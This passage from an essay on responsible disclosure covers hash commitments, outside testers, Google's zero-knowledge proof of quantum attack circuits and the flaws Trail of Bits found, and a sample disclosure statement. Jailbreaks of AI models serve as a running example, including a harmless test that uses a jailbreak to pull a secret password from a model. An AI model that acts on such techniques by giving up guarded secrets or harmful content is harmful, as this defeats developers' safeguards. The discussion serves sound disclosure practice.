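A finder has to reveal the whole file to open its hash, so the team in the example posts one hash for the general method and another for the exact prompts. It can then publish the method in March 2027 and keep the prompts secret. A researcher who gets private access to the prompts can still check that they are the ones the team had in January.

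A hash doesn't show that a finding is true. A dishonest finder could post hashes of ten claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so finders should number their hashes and account for all of them. They should also record exactly which file they hashed. Google's quantum researchers changed the hashes in the second version of a paper because they had switched to a different way of hashing their secret designs, and they had to explain that the designs themselves had not changed.

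### Asking a third party to repeat the result

A trusted third party can check whether a finding is true without publishing it. In the example, the outside tester should choose its own harmful requests, because the evaluation team might have picked unusually easy ones. The tester can then publish the number of attempts and successes without describing the technique.

The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 have had a weaker check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His confirmation is useful because it came from outside the labs. But Whitehouse works for a close ally of the US government, and he published nothing that would let others judge how carefully his agency had checked.

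An independent group might be more convincing. *Cryptographers Form Review Group Amid AI Encryption Rumors* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 21 cryptographers have formed a group to review possible breaks in encryption. Such a group could examine a secret attack and report whether it works, as long as the finder is willing to share it and the members are free to say so if it fails.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

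A zero-knowledge proof lets people check that a claim is true without learning the secret behind it. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security company that attacked one of these proofs, gives a simple example. Someone runs a program that adds two secret numbers and proves that the answer was 5. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

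In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used such a proof to announce that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography protecting Bitcoin with fewer resources than earlier methods required. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, wanted to publish the resources the attack would need, because people who overestimate them may put off replacing their encryption. But they withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would run. They also worried that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so they needed a way to support theirs. Google discussed the release with the US government and urged other researchers to do the same, according to Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

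The proof covers one part of the attack, an operation called point addition, which the full attack repeats 28 times. It shows that Google has two circuits for this operation:

| | Fewer qubits | Fewer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) | At most 1,175 | At most 1,425 |
| Expensive operations, which largely determine the running time | At most 2.7 million | At most 2.1 million |

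A program ran each circuit on 9,024 test inputs generated from the circuit itself, so that Google couldn't simply choose easy ones. If a circuit gave the wrong answer on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99^9024 ≈ 2^(−130)

which is close enough to zero to ignore. A quantum attack can tolerate a few wrong answers, so the circuits don't have to be perfect.

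Readers can work out from there how many operations the full attack needs. Looking up values in a table adds about 200,000 resource-intensive operations to each point addition. For the circuit with fewer qubits, 28 additions therefore need about 81 million, which is within the 90 million that Google announced. But the proof doesn't cover Google's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

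The proof also depended on software that had flaws. In April Trail of Bits forged a proof of an impossible circuit, one that used no resource-intensive operations, and Google's checker accepted it. One flaw let these operations go uncounted, and another let a circuit erase information in a way that a quantum computer can't. Google fixed the software, and the flaws didn't affect its claims about its own circuits. Trail of Bits could find them only because Google had published the simulator and instructions for generating proofs. Anyone who uses a zero-knowledge proof should publish the checking code so that others can find flaws in it.

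The secret lasted about two months, according to *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) by Craig Gidney, who helped write the paper. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits that needed similar resources. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* says the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney is closer to the events. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the team's earlier papers, one of which described a more efficient way to do the multiplication that the circuits rely on. Finders who plan to withhold a method should check whether they have already published most of it.

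Gidney now thinks researchers should publish such results openly. He argues that announcing a secret draws attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. These are good reasons to expect such a secret to be short-lived, but whether it is still worth keeping depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. No existing quantum computer could run Google's attack, so two months of secrecy probably protected nobody, whereas F5 could easily have fixed nginx in that time.

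For jailbreaks, a trusted tester is more practical than a zero-knowledge proof. Google could prove its claim because an ordinary computer can simulate the circuits and check the answers exactly. A finder usually can't run a developer's hosted model inside a proof, and no simple program can decide whether an answer would help an attacker.

### What withheld methods cost science

Neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof lets other researchers build on a result. Trail of Bits points out that the papers researchers later cite and improve are usually those with clear methods that others can replicate. Others can contribute improvements, as Schrottenloher did by matching Google's circuits and slightly reducing the number of resource-intensive operations. Bischoff reports that some experts wonder whether hiding methods will become normal as companies do more of the research.

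Jailbreak results are especially hard to check without the prompts. A success rate of 41 in 50 could mean that the technique is powerful or that the team chose easy requests. The rate also depends on how the team counted partial answers. Even with the prompts, nobody can repeat the test on a hosted model after the developer changes it. Developers could help by keeping the old version available to researchers but not to the public.

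The finder can repair some of the damage by publishing a harmless version of the test. For example, the finder could tell a model to keep a made-up password secret and then use the technique to extract it. Other researchers could study how the technique works without producing anything dangerous, although a model might reveal a password more readily than instructions for a cyberattack.

Sharing the full details with vetted researchers helps more, but it doesn't replace publication. A few readers will miss mistakes that a whole field would catch, and researchers without access can't build on the work. If the finder or the developer chooses who gets access, they may leave out likely critics. Those with access may also be reluctant to criticize. Soghoian thinks the experts who know about the cryptographic weaknesses would risk losing access to further information if they spoke publicly. An independent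 body should therefore choose the researchers, who should be free to publish their conclusions, including a failure to repeat the result.

### When to withhold something permanently

A finder should never publish a model's instructions for making a chemical weapon, because they stay dangerous. Other scientists need to know that the model gave usable instructions and how an expert judged them, but hardly any need the instructions themselves. Finders should perhaps also withhold prompts that reliably produce such answers, at least while the prompts work on any model that people can still get.

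Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw roughly the same line. They propose narrower non-disclosure agreements that would let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed period. Babbush and colleagues defend withholding their circuits on different grounds. Organizations need years to replace elliptic-curve cryptography, and finders often delay publishing flaws that are hard to fix. That justifies a long hold but not a permanent one, because the circuits will become much less dangerous as people move to other encryption.

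The objection to permanent withholding is that a hold without an end becomes suppression. Outsiders can't tell whether the holder is preventing an attack or avoiding embarrassment, and the holder never has to explain why. Requiring permanent secrecy can also lead people to disclose publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X because the alternative is a non-disclosure agreement with no end date.

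This objection is strong when a team withholds a whole finding, but much weaker when it withholds a particular file. A team that says "we will never publish these 50 prompts" has still told the public that the weakness exists, how serious it was and which developers fixed it. An outside reviewer can check every year or two whether the prompts still need to be secret.

In their joint statement on the cryptographic weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how long they will withhold their methods or the dates of discovery. The methods could remain dangerous for as long as people use the affected encryption. The dates are much less useful to an attacker, so the companies could promise to release them once they have moved their own systems to the new standards.

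### What a disclosure statement should record

A paper about a security weakness should include a short statement of how its authors handled disclosure. For the three-developer example, a statement in the paper of March 15, 2027 could contain the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whom did the team tell? | Developers A, B and C, and one outside tester |
| When? | The developers on January 11 and the tester on January 18 |
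| What did they do? | A blocked the technique on February 1, B on February 12 and C on March 8. C didn't reply before the deadline. The tester repeated the result on January 25. |
| What is the team withholding? | The exact prompts and the harmful answers |
| Until when? | The prompts until a review on March 15, 2028, and the answers permanently |
| Who decides? | A named outside reviewer with no financial ties to the team or the developers |

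The statement should also include the hashes and instructions for researchers on how to apply for access to the prompts. If a developer disputes the severity of the weakness, the team should report the developer's reasons alongside its own.

A team that notified nobody should say so and explain why. If a paper doesn't mention contacting a company, readers can't tell whether anyone did, which is the problem Lent and colleagues had. A sentence such as "we notified no one, because the models we tested are no longer in use" would be enough.
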